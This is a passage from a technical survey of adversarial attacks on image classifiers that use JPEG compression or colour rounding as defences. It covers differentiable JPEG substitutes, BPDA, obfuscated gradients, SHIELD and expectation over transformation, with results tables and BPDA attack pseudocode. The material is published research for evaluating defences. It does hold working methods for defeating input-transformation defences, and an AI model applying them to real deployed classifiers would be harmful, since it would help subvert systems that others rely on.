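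Another option is to draw a new JPEG quality at random for each step. Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner (2021) did this in *TAFIM*, with qualities between 1 and 99, when they trained a network to add protective perturbations to photographs of faces. They had found that training at one quality gave limited protection at others. Drawing at random needs one compression per step instead of several, and covers settings that a fixed list would miss.

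### Results against real JPEG

Shin and Song used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, and the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. They used the imitation JPEG only to make the adversarial images. The defended classifier ran TensorFlow's real JPEG encoder and decoder, so any mismatch between the two would weaken the attack. I-FGSM took 10 steps of ε/10 each.

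The table gives the classifier's accuracy after untargeted attacks, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Model the attacker planned for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 1/255 | No JPEG | 12.2% | 36.8% | 45.8% | 51.6% |
| FGSM, ε = 1/255 | Quality 25 | 59.9% | 51.6% | 45.3% | 22.5% |
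| FGSM, ε = 1/255 | All four | 20.9% | 27.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| I-FGSM, ε = 1/255 | No JPEG | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| I-FGSM, ε = 1/255 | Quality 25 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| I-FGSM, ε = 1/255 | All four | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| I-FGSM, ε = 3/255 | No JPEG | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| I-FGSM, ε = 3/255 | Quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| I-FGSM, ε = 3/255 | All four | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

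JPEG compression at quality 25 looks like a good defense against static attackers. It lowers accuracy on clean images by 10.5 percentage points but keeps accuracy above 50% under both FGSM and I-FGSM at ε = 1/255. It also removes I-FGSM's advantage over FGSM, which is large against the undefended classifier.

When the attacker accounts for JPEG compression at quality 25, I-FGSM with the same tiny budget cuts accuracy at that quality from 52.0% to 12.9%. Without compression, the same images barely reduce the classifier's accuracy, which remains 62.2%. Most of the loss appears only after compression, as in the example of the coefficient at 14.

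Covering four models weakens the attack when the budget is this small. At quality 25, the combined attack leaves accuracy at 27.9%, about twice as high as the specialized attack does. At ε = 3/255, the combined attack brings accuracy to 10.6% or less in all four cases.

For the targeted attacks, the table gives success rates, so higher figures mean a stronger attack:

| I-FGSM budget | Model the attacker planned for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
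|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 7/255 | No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| ε = 7/255 | Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| ε = 7/255 | All four | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |
| ε = 9/255 | No JPEG | 98.3% | 25.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| ε = 9/255 | Quality 75 | 72.3% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| ε = 9/255 | All four | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.4% | 82.9% |

Shin and Song's abstract advertises a success rate up to 691 times that of the baseline. That figure compares 69.1% with 0.1%, at quality 25 and ε = 7/255. On 1,000 images, 0.1% is a single success, so one more lucky image for the static attacker would have halved the ratio. At quality 75 and the same budget, the combined attack succeeded about nine times as often as the static one. The absolute rates are the better evidence: at ε = 9/255, the combined attack reached 82.9% at quality 25 and over 93% everywhere else. (The paper's text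 gives the 82.9% as 89.2%, apparently with two digits swapped.)

At these larger budgets, the combined attack beat the specialized attacks at the settings they were designed for, with 69.1% against 64.5% at quality 25. This may be because heavy compression gives most coefficients a slope near zero, and the milder settings supply a gradient for them.

Shin and Song tested the combined attack only at the JPEG quality settings used to create it, so it is unclear how well it works at settings between those or below 25. This matters to anyone attacking a service whose settings are unknown.

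### Other substitutes for rounding

The cubic is one of many functions that could stand in for rounding. Each gives the attacker a different picture of JPEG.

**Straight-through rounding** is the simplest approach. The attacker applies real rounding in the forward pass, then computes the gradient as if rounding had a slope of 1. This is a simple case of BPDA, a more general method that attackers used against other input transformations in 2018. *MetaCloak-JPEG* uses straight-through rounding at the quantization step, so its classifier receives a properly rounded image.

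But with a slope of 1, the quantization steps cancel out of the gradient. The *MetaCloak-JPEG* pipeline has no chroma subsampling, so every other operation also cancels with its inverse. Apart from any clipping at the end, the gradient passes back through this JPEG unchanged. The backward pass therefore gives the optimizer no signal about which frequencies JPEG will distort, although *MetaCloak-JPEG* presents the substitute as a way to provide one. Compression affects the attack only because the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the compressed image instead of the original.

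**Sine waves** can approximate the staircase shape of rounding. Korus and Memon (2019), in *Neural Imaging Pipelines*, needed a differentiable JPEG to train a camera's image processing so that later edits would be easier to detect. They settled on

r(u) = u − sin(2πu) / 2π

Its slope is 1 − cos(2πu), which is 0 at the center of a rounding interval and 2 at the edges. Like the cubic, it gives larger gradients to coefficients near an edge. Because it has no jumps, it passes through 0.5 at the edge, where real rounding returns 0 or 1. This makes the simulated compression too gentle. Korus and Memon found that their version at quality 50 distorted images about as much as the standard codec at quality 80. An attacker who used it would therefore be optimizing against a weaker defense than the real one.

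More sine waves bring the curve closer to a staircase. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) uses a Fourier series for this, in a system that recovers a camera's raw data from a JPEG file, and treats the number of terms as a trade-off between accuracy and computation. With ten terms the series is

r(u) = u − Σₖ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ sin(2πku) / kπ, for k = 1 to 10

The approximation fits the staircase well, but its slope is poor because adding sine waves makes the flat parts ripple. The slope is 1 at u = 0.10, −1 at u = 0.15 and 21 at the rounding edge, and it is negative over nearly half of each interval. Where it is negative, a gradient attack pushes the coefficient in the wrong direction.

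**Additive noise** replaces rounding with a random error of the same size. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes the usual form, which adds to each coefficient a random amount of up to half a step in either direction. The slope is 1, as with straight-through rounding. Real rounding errors have the same distribution when coefficients are spread evenly within each rounding interval. The approximation fails for coefficients near zero, which JPEG rounds to zero. For example, JPEG at quality 75 flattens a faint checkerboard, but noise would preserve it on average, so an attacker using noise would expect the pattern to survive.

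Soft rounding gives each nearby whole number a probability and returns their average, weighted by those probabilities. A setting controls how concentrated the probabilities are on the nearest number. Sharper settings resemble real rounding more closely and have slopes nearer to zero, except around the points halfway between whole numbers.

Researchers have developed soft rounding mainly to make JPEG suit neural networks. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) had pursued the same aim by using a differentiable JPEG to learn better quantization tables. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* trains the soft quantizer along with the classifier, which gave higher accuracy than noise, the cubic or straight-through rounding in all four of its comparisons. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) also adopts soft quantizers, arguing that earlier trainable versions of JPEG relied too heavily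 on rough approximations. Neither result shows which method works best for attackers, who need a substitute that predicts the output of an ordinary JPEG encoder.

The slopes at the two values from the worked example sum up how these methods differ:

| Substitute | Slope at u = 0.1 | Slope at u = 0.4 | What it misses about real rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.03 | 0.48 | Returns values between the permitted levels |
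| Single sine | 0.19 | 1.81 | Much too gentle near the edges |
| Ten-term Fourier series | 1 | 1 | Ripples where real rounding is flat |
| Additive noise | 1 | 1 | Doesn't erase small coefficients |
| Straight-through | 1 | 1 | Nothing in the forward pass; the backward pass ignores step sizes |
| Soft rounding | Depends on sharpness | Depends on sharpness | Blurs the jump at the edges |

### Caps, clipping and other omissions

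Besides the rounding of coefficients, other operations in JPEG also lack a usable gradient. Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable JPEG*, reviewed the existing differentiable versions and found that they overlooked the rounding and capping of the quantization steps, the limit on decoded pixel values, and the dropping of fractions when the encoder turns the quality setting into a scale factor. Reich's master's thesis, *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models* (2023), contains the same work and gives the fullest account.

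Shin and Song's version has none of them. The missing cap matters most at low quality. At quality 1, their formula multiplies the standard table by 50, so the lowest-frequency step becomes 800, while a real encoder caps it at 255. The imitation then wipes out most of the picture. In one example from the thesis, its output typically differed from real JPEG's by 32 gray levels at quality 1 and by fewer than 2 at quality 50.

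The largest brightness step in the standard table is 121, and scaling raises it to the cap only at quality 23 and below. Shin and Song tested no quality below 25, so the missing cap can't have affected their results.

The ten-term Fourier version does limit the decoded pixels, but with a hard cutoff, so any pixel outside the range gets a gradient of zero. Reich instead gave values outside the range a small slope of 0.001. He applied the same soft limit to the quantization steps and used the cubic in place of both rounding and dropping fractions. In a second version, he used the real operations in the forward pass and the slopes of these substitutes in the backward pass. He called this a straight-through method too, although the ordinary kind uses a constant slope of 1.

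Reich compared attacks on a ResNet-50 using 5,000 ImageNet validation images. For each quality from 1 to 99, he made adversarial images with a differentiable JPEG at that quality, then tested them after real JPEG compression at the same quality. Besides the methods above, he included one by Xie and colleagues, which rounds properly in the forward pass and uses the slope of a tanh curve in the backward pass. The table also gives, in gray levels, each method's typical error in imitating real JPEG, which Reich measured on 14 other images.

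| Differentiable JPEG | Typical error, qualities 1–99 | Typical error, qualities 1–10 | Accuracy after I-FGSM, qualities 1–99 | Accuracy after I-FGSM, qualities 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 66.8% | 33.4% |
| Ten-term Fourier series | 3.2 | 8.6 | 43.4% | 24.4% |
| Xie and colleagues | 2.5 | 6.7 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Shin and Song | 3.0 | 7.1 | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| Reich, substitutes throughout | 1.9 | 3.1 | 14.4% | 8.0% |
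| Reich, real operations forward | 1.7 | 2.2 | 15.0% | 8.4% |

These attacks used ε = 3/255 and 10 steps. At ε = 9/255, Shin and Song's version left accuracy at 6.9%, and Reich's two versions left it at 6.5% and 7.2%.

The added details made the imitation of JPEG much more accurate. Reich and colleagues report an average gain of 3.47 decibels over the best earlier method, and 9.51 decibels under strong compression, which cuts the typical error to about a third. But attacks using the improved version beat those using the 2017 version by less than a percentage point on average. The difference was clearest at qualities 1 to 3, where few people would want to use the images. The most accurate imitation did not produce the strongest I-FGSM attacks.

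### The slope matters more than the fit

Reich then kept everything else fixed and changed only the rounding function. These are accuracies after I-FGSM at ε = 3/255:

| Rounding function | Qualities 1–99 | Qualities 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 14.4% | 8.0% |
| Sigmoid steps | 20.3% | 6.3% |
| Tanh steps | 22.5% | 15.2% |
| Linear, with a constant slope of 0.1 | 25.7% | 22.4% |
| Ten-term Fourier series | 39.5% | 20.2% |

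The linear function approximated JPEG almost exactly as well as the cubic did, but attacks using it left the classifier's accuracy 11 points higher. The linear function lacks the cubic's variation in slope. Since both attacks had the same budget and targeted the same classifier, the gap is good evidence that favoring coefficients near a rounding edge makes an attack stronger.

The Fourier series did worst over the full range. Reich attributes this to its repeated rises and falls, which is consistent with the negative slopes calculated above. Korus and Memon's single sine wave has no ripples and is steepest at the edges, like the cubic, so it might do much better, but Reich didn't test it. Sigmoid steps gave stronger attacks than the cubic at qualities 1 to 10.

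A separate comparison of ordinary straight-through rounding with Reich's version is harder to interpret. The table lists 25.3% for a constant slope and 7.2% for his, both at ε = 3/255, but his other results show 7.2% at ε = 9/255 and 15.0% at ε = 3/255. The 25.3% probably belongs to ε = 3/255, because I-FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and a constant slope of 1 should therefore perform about like a constant slope of 0.1, which left 25.7%. If so, Reich's version gained the attacker about 10 points rather than the 18 points in the table.

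### Longer attacks and a learned copy of JPEG

All of these comparisons used FGSM or a 10-step I-FGSM. Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos object in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* that differentiable JPEG had not been extended to stronger attacks. Using more steps makes a large difference by itself.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied newer compression methods based on neural networks and included ordinary JPEG for comparison. They attacked a ResNet-50 behind JPEG in several ways, using 10 steps of PGD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In one attack, they trained a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, to reproduce JPEG's output. They then used real JPEG in the forward pass and took the gradient from the U-Net.

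| How the attacker handled JPEG | Accuracy, ε = 4/255 | Accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it (static attack) | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| Straight-through, slope of 1 | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| Cubic rounding | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Learned U-Net copy | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The defended classifier was 70.3% accurate without an attack. A static attacker with a budget of four gray levels lowered its accuracy by less than five percentage points, which would make JPEG look like an excellent defense.

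Straight-through rounding removed most of that apparent protection. Its gradient contains almost no information about JPEG, but computing the classifier's gradient at the compressed image was enough. The cubic approximation worked better, in line with Reich's results, and the U-Net worked best. Räber and colleagues suggest that gradients flow more freely through the learned copy. When they only tried to make JPEG distort the image as much as possible, accuracy at ε = 4/255 stayed at 68.7%, so the attacker also needs the classifier's gradient.

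The cubic approximation needs no refinement if the attack runs for enough steps. With 400 steps on a sample of 5,000 images, it reduced accuracy to 0.26% at ε = 4/255 and to 1.44% at ε = 2/255, a change of two gray levels.

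## Input transformations on ImageNet and the attack that broke them, 2017 and 2018

Rounding gives a gradient attack no useful gradient to follow. Shin and Song saw this as an obstacle to remove, but Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) saw it as something defenders could use. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, they compared five transformations on ImageNet and concluded that a strong one should be both random and hard to differentiate. A few months later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got past all five in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. For four of them, including JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, they used a method that doesn't need the transformation's gradient.

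### Five transformations in front of a ResNet-50

Three of the five transformations were JPEG compression at quality 75, rounding colors to 3 bits, and cropping. Rounding to 3 bits leaves eight values per color channel, about 36 apart on the 0-to-255 scale, which is roughly twice the spacing of 4-bit rounding. The cropping defense averages the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops of the image.

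Guo and colleagues were most hopeful about the remaining two transformations. Total variance minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image consistent with them. Image quilting replaces each small patch of the image with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches.

They attacked a ResNet-50 with FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, all untargeted. They measured the size of the changes by normalized L2 distance, which divides the length of the perturbation by the length of the image and averages over N images:

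(1/N) Σ ‖xₙ − xₙ′‖₂ / ‖xₙ‖₂

A value of 0.06 means that the perturbation's L2 norm is 6% of the image's. If the typical (root-mean-square) pixel value is half of full brightness, the typical change is about 8 gray levels. The same perturbation gets a higher score on a dark image than on a bright one.

Guo and colleagues made larger Carlini-Wagner perturbations by multiplying a finished perturbation by a constant. This is weaker than searching directly for the most harmful perturbation of the larger size, because the attack, run with the confidence margin κ set to zero, had searched for the smallest perturbation that worked.

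### What the attacker had in each experiment

Three of the experiments differ in which network the attacker used to make the adversarial images.

| Attacker made the images against | Images then went through the transformation to | Guo and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ResNet-50 | The same network | White-box |
| An ordinary ResNet-50 | A ResNet-50 retrained on transformed images | Black-box |
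| The retrained ResNet-50 | The same retrained network | Gray-box |

None of these attacks accounted for the transformation, so all three are static. That includes the "white-box" experiment, although Guo and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the defense strategy.

Without a transformation, FGSM fooled the ordinary network on 80% to 90% of images, and the other attacks fooled it on nearly all of them. Applying any of the five transformations to the images first restored some of the lost accuracy. Cropping was especially effective, letting the network correctly label 40% to 60% of the adversarial images, compared with a maximum of 76% on clean ones.

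Retraining the network on transformed images made every transformation much more effective, including JPEG and color rounding. Guo and colleagues attributed the gain to the network learning to handle transformed images. But retraining also meant that the adversarial images had been made for a different network from the one being tested, as in Das and colleagues' tests of vaccination. The black-box experiment can't separate these two causes.

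The gray-box experiment gave the attacker the retrained network. Guo and colleagues called JPEG and 3-bit color "weak defenses" in this setting. The other three transformations worked better. At a normalized distance of 0.06, they left accuracy between 31% and 50%, depending on the transformation and the attack.

Guo and colleagues report that their best defense eliminates 60% of strong white-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. They name total variance minimization and image quilting as their strongest defenses, so these figures don't measure how well JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction works.

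### The argument for random, non-differentiable defenses

Guo and colleagues argued that a transformation's strength depends on whether an attacker can build it into the attack. They expected median filtering to be weak because gradients pass through it, as He's group had found.

Total variance minimization and quilting are much harder to differentiate through, because the first solves an optimization problem for every image and the second picks patches from a database and cuts them to fit. Total variance minimization also selects a new set of pixels at random each time, and quilting can choose at random among several similar patches. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation that works for the whole range of images the defense might produce, which is harder than fooling the classifier on one known image.

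JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction are non-differentiable but not random, and both did badly in the gray-box experiment. Guo and colleagues concluded from this that randomness was especially important to a defense.

The result also casts doubt on non-differentiability as a defense. The gray-box attacker targeted only the retrained network, without differentiating JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction, and many of the perturbations still worked after the transformation. One likely reason is that both operations change the image only slightly, a property that Athalye and colleagues used in their attack.

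### The real transformation forward, the identity backward

Write the classifier as f and the transformation as g, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). Athalye and colleagues' method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real g in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it replaces g with a differentiable function that behaves similarly. For a transformation whose output stays close to its input, the simplest choice is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. Its slope is 1, so

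∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

In practice, the attacker transforms the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and applies that gradient to the untransformed one. For an untargeted attack with budget ε and step size α, the procedure is:

```
x_adv = x
repeat N times:
    z     = g(x_adv)                      # real JPEG or real rounding
    grad  = gradient of loss(f(z), y) with respect to z
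    x_adv = x_adv + α * sign(grad)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - ε, x + ε)     # stay within the budget
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)             # stay a valid image
```

A targeted attack uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step. Replacing `z = g(x_adv)` with `z = x_adv` turns the straight-through attack into ordinary I-FGSM, a static attack. The straight-through attack was much stronger than the static one in Räber and colleagues' test of JPEG.

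The method takes little programming. In *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a library of attack tools, a user wraps the defense in one line of code and specifies the identity function as its substitute in the backward pass. The attacker must be able to run the transformation but, unlike with differentiable JPEG, doesn't need to know how it works internally.

### Why a slope of 1 is a reasonable guess

A slope of 1 describes rounding correctly over longer distances, although the slope is zero at almost every point. With 3-bit color, raising a pixel by a full interval of 36.4 gray levels always raises the rounded value by 36.4, so the average slope is exactly 1.

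It is also accurate on average across many pixels, because the few that cross a rounding threshold offset those whose rounded values don't change.

Take a single pixel with the value 125. The two nearest permitted levels are 109.3 and 145.7, and the edge between them is at 127.5, so the classifier receives 109.3. Suppose the loss would rise if the classifier received a brighter pixel. The true gradient with respect to the original pixel is zero, because moving from 125 to 126 changes nothing after rounding, and an attack that used it would leave the pixel alone. BPDA ignores the zero and raises the pixel to 126. If the gradient keeps its sign, the attack continues like this:

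| Step | Pixel before the step | Value the classifier receives | Pixel after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 109.3 | 126 |
| 2 | 126 | 109.3 | 127 |
| 3 | 127 | 109.3 | 128 |
| 4 | 128 | 145.7 | Depends on the new gradient |

The first two steps don't change the classifier's input. The third moves the pixel past a rounding threshold, so a change of 3 gray levels becomes a change of 36. The fourth step uses the gradient at the new value, so the attack can reverse direction if the jump was too large.

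Some pixels can't reach the threshold where they would round to a different value. If each pixel can change by at most 8 gray levels, one that starts at 112 can rise only to 120, which still rounds to 109.3. Under an L∞ limit, these wasted changes don't reduce how much the attacker can change other pixels. Under an L2 limit, they use up budget that would be more effective on pixels near a threshold. The cubic substitute can distinguish those pixels from the rest, but a constant slope can't.

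Athalye and colleagues report that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with true gradients, because no single step is exactly right. They ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations as needed. They also found that the forward pass has to use the real transformation. Against two other defenses, using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes either did not work at all or was many times less effective.

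### Results against JPEG and color rounding

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3, which labels 78% of clean ImageNet images correctly, on 1,000 random test images. Each attack had to make the model output a randomly chosen label. They preferred targeted attacks because an untargeted attack can succeed by causing an error that may not be meaningful, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman.

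Athalye, Carlini and Wagner first reproduced Guo and colleagues' results with this classifier. The strongest of the five defenses had kept accuracy above 60% at a normalized distance of 0.01, the smallest distance tested in the original study. They then attacked JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction with BPDA, treating each transformation as the identity function when computing gradients. For cropping, they averaged gradients over random draws of the transformation. For total variance minimization and quilting, they combined the two techniques.

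At the same distance of 0.01, the attack reached its target on every image, and the accuracy of the strongest defense fell to 0%. Athalye and colleagues describe the perturbation in one place as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 and in another as 0.005. The smaller number must be correct, because a normalized distance of 0.01 on an image of medium brightness is about 0.005, or just over one gray level per value.

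They give the 0% figure only for the strongest defense, not for each transformation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested transformations separately in *Feature Distillation*, rerunning the released attack code for 100 iterations on Inception v3. They found that bit-depth reduction gave no protection and that JPEG at quality 75 left accuracy at 0%. JPEG at quality 10 left it at 45%, but this heavier compression also cut accuracy on clean images from 78% to 61%.

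Athalye's group could reproduce Guo and colleagues' measurements, but the group's attack contradicts the conclusion that these defenses would hold against an attacker who knows about them. Guo and colleagues had set out to find transformations that work against such an attacker, yet when comparing their defenses with adversarial training, they acknowledged assuming that the attacker did not know the transformation. They later told Athalye's group that quilting might be stronger against an attacker without complete information about the process. This is little help to a defender using JPEG at quality 75, because an attacker could guess the settings.

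### Obfuscated gradients

A defense masks gradients if it leaves an attacker without useful ones. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where this follows necessarily from the defense's design. They distinguish three causes:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because of a non-differentiable step such as rounding.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defense involves chance.
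- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, in which the product of many slopes shrinks toward zero or grows out of control.

JPEG and bit-depth reduction shatter gradients. If a tester runs I-FGSM through real JPEG, every gradient is zero and the attack returns the clean image. Measured accuracy therefore stays the same at any perturbation budget, and the defense appears perfect. But Shin and Song's static attack, which ignored JPEG altogether, cut accuracy to 9.5% on images compressed at quality 75, with changes of three gray levels. Adversarial images therefore existed within a small budget, but I-FGSM could not find them because its gradients were zero.

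A failed search is evidence of robustness only if the search would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest it would not have:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images, although an unlimited attacker could simply substitute a picture of something else.
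- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Running I-FGSM through real JPEG produces at least the second, third and fifth signs. A defense can also mask gradients without showing any of the listed signs.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues studied, is related to color rounding. It replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros showing which of a series of thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defenders combined this with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack at ε = 0.031, about 8 gray levels. Yet adversarial images made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign that the white-box attack must have been missing effective adversarial images,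 since an attacker with less knowledge had done better. BPDA brought accuracy down to 30%, lower than the roughly 50% for adversarial training without the encoding.

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defenses in the study, all from papers accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and one partially, each under the conditions its designers had set. The other two used adversarial training without obfuscating gradients, and their reported results stood.

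*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that non-differentiable layers make gradient masking much more likely. It recommends that anyone testing a defense write a differentiable version of such layers where possible and use BPDA elsewhere, approximating a filter with the identity function if its output is close to its input.

Withstanding BPDA does not show that a defense is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the newer defenses they examined, although the designers of almost all of them had tested against adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without changing it to suit the new one.

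### When the identity is a poor substitute

The identity function can't replace thermometer encoding, which turns one number into ten. Athalye and colleagues instead used a function that is zero below each threshold and rises steadily above it.

Using the identity to approximate a transformation's gradient is also a problem when the output is the same size as the input but not close to it. Cropping and enlarging a photograph, for example, moves its contents, so the identity applies gradients from the transformed image to the wrong pixels in the original.

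Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, measured how much a poor substitute can weaken an attack. They studied BaRT, a defense that sends each image through a random sequence of transformations. Their version drew ten at a time from a pool that included JPEG, color rounding, blurring, added noise, cropping and swirling. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and ran 40-step PGD attacks with ε = 16/255.

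They compared the exact gradient with the identity and with a small neural network trained to imitate each transformation. They use the name BPDA only for the neural network, as BaRT's designers did, although the identity is also a form of BPDA. The table gives the defended classifier's accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Transformations in the pool | No attack | Exact gradient | Identity | Learned copy | Exact where available, learned copy elsewhere |
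|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21, all differentiable | 87.4% | 26.1% | 41.3% | 65.3% | – |
| 26, some not differentiable | 88.1% | – | 36.5% | 52.3% | 25.2% |

For the differentiable pool, replacing the pool with the identity function when computing gradients would have overstated the defense's accuracy under attack by 15 points, compared with using the exact gradient. Replacing it with the learned copy would have overstated the accuracy by 39 points.

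Sitawarin and colleagues offer several reasons why the learned copy did badly. Each output pixel of the small network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network could not reproduce a crop of a 224-pixel image. It was also trained on unaltered images, but during the attack it received images that other transformations had already altered. Finally, the gradient passes through ten substitutes in a row, so a single poor substitute can spoil the result.

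Learned copies are not always worse than the identity. In a test by Räber and colleagues, a U-Net trained to imitate JPEG gave a much stronger attack than straight-through rounding. That network had to learn only one transformation, and JPEG doesn't move objects within the image.

The 15-point gap doesn't measure how well the identity works for JPEG or color rounding individually, because the sequences also contained crops and swirls. Sitawarin and colleagues also replaced true rounding with Shin and Song's cubic in both operations, so "exact" means exact for that smoothed version.

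The identity should become a less reliable substitute for JPEG as quality falls, because the output moves further from the input. This is a reason to be cautious about the 45% accuracy that Liu and colleagues found at quality 10. Their attack used a constant slope and only 100 iterations. Reich's cubic version left a ResNet-50 only 8.0% accurate on average at qualities 1 to 10. The networks and budgets differed, but a better substitute or a longer attack might well have removed much of the apparent protection at quality 10.

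Researchers still use the identity where exact gradients are impractical to compute. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) concerns defenses that clean an image with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in many steps. Computing gradients through all those steps takes a lot of time and memory, so the paper's BPDA attack treats the whole process as the identity. Accuracy under such an attack is best read as an upper limit on the defense's robustness.

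Sitawarin and colleagues advised designers of random defenses to use only differentiable transformations, the reverse of what Guo and colleagues had recommended. If the transformations are differentiable, testers can measure the defense reliably, and defenders can train the network on attacks that account for them.

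## Randomized and redesigned compression after 2018

An attacker who knows how a defender compresses images can design an attack that accounts for the compression. Some defenders responded by choosing the JPEG quality at random. Others changed which frequencies JPEG rounds most coarsely, or replaced JPEG with neural networks trained to compress images.

### SHIELD: a random quality for every block

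Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, turned their earlier vaccination ensemble into a randomized defense for ImageNet. It classifies an image in three steps:

1. Divide the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and compress each block at a JPEG quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Das and colleagues call this stochastic local quantization.
2. Give the resulting patchwork to four versions of a ResNet-50, each retrained on images compressed at one of the four qualities.
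3. Output the label that gets the most votes.

A 299 by 299 pixel image has 1,444 blocks, counting the partial ones at the edges, so an attacker can't try every combination of compression qualities. Mixing qualities within an image is also meant as a compromise, because heavier compression removes more of the perturbation but also more of the subject.

The table gives accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The JPEG and median-filter rows use the original network without retraining.

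| Defense | Clean images | Carlini-Wagner L2 | DeepFool | I-FGSM, ε = 4 | FGSM, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| Median 3×3 | 71.1% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

The Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool results are a weak test of SHIELD, because even the mildest JPEG setting undoes almost all of those attacks. Both attacks stop at the smallest change that fools the model, and Das and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner with its confidence margin set to zero. They state in the abstract that their approaches eliminate up to 98% of gray-box attacks, but plain JPEG achieved that figure, against DeepFool, while SHIELD eliminated 94%.

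SHIELD did better than plain JPEG against FGSM and I-FGSM, whose perturbations were more than 20 times as large, but it beat the best single JPEG setting by only three or four percentage points. The attacks targeted the original network instead of the four retrained ones, so part of the gain may come from the change of network.

Das and colleagues also tested eight retrained networks that each compressed the whole image at a fixed quality. That ensemble scored 59.9% against FGSM at ε = 4, slightly more than SHIELD, so randomness did not produce SHIELD's results, though the ensemble needed twice as many classifications. SHIELD randomized the quality to stop attackers who planned for the compression, but the original experiments included no such attackers. Das and colleagues knew about Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG and about BPDA, but considered it unclear whether Shin and Song's attack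 would work against SHIELD.

### Expectation over transformation

The usual way to attack a randomized defense is to find an image that fools the classifier on average over the defense's random choices. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) called this expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They used it to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles, including a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier labeled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

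An ordinary targeted attack looks for an image x′ that makes the target label as probable as possible. EOT averages over transformations t drawn from a distribution T:

maximize E[log P(target label | t(x′))], with t drawn from T

At each step, the attacker samples several transformations, computes the gradient through each, and updates the image using the average. For random JPEG, this requires replacing rounding with a differentiable approximation, such as Shin and Song's cubic.

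Suppose a defender compresses each image at quality 20 or quality 80, with equal probability. An untargeted attacker wants to raise the loss and can change three pixels by one gray level each. These are invented gradients of the loss:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 20 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Quality 80 | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| Average | +3 | −1 | −1 |

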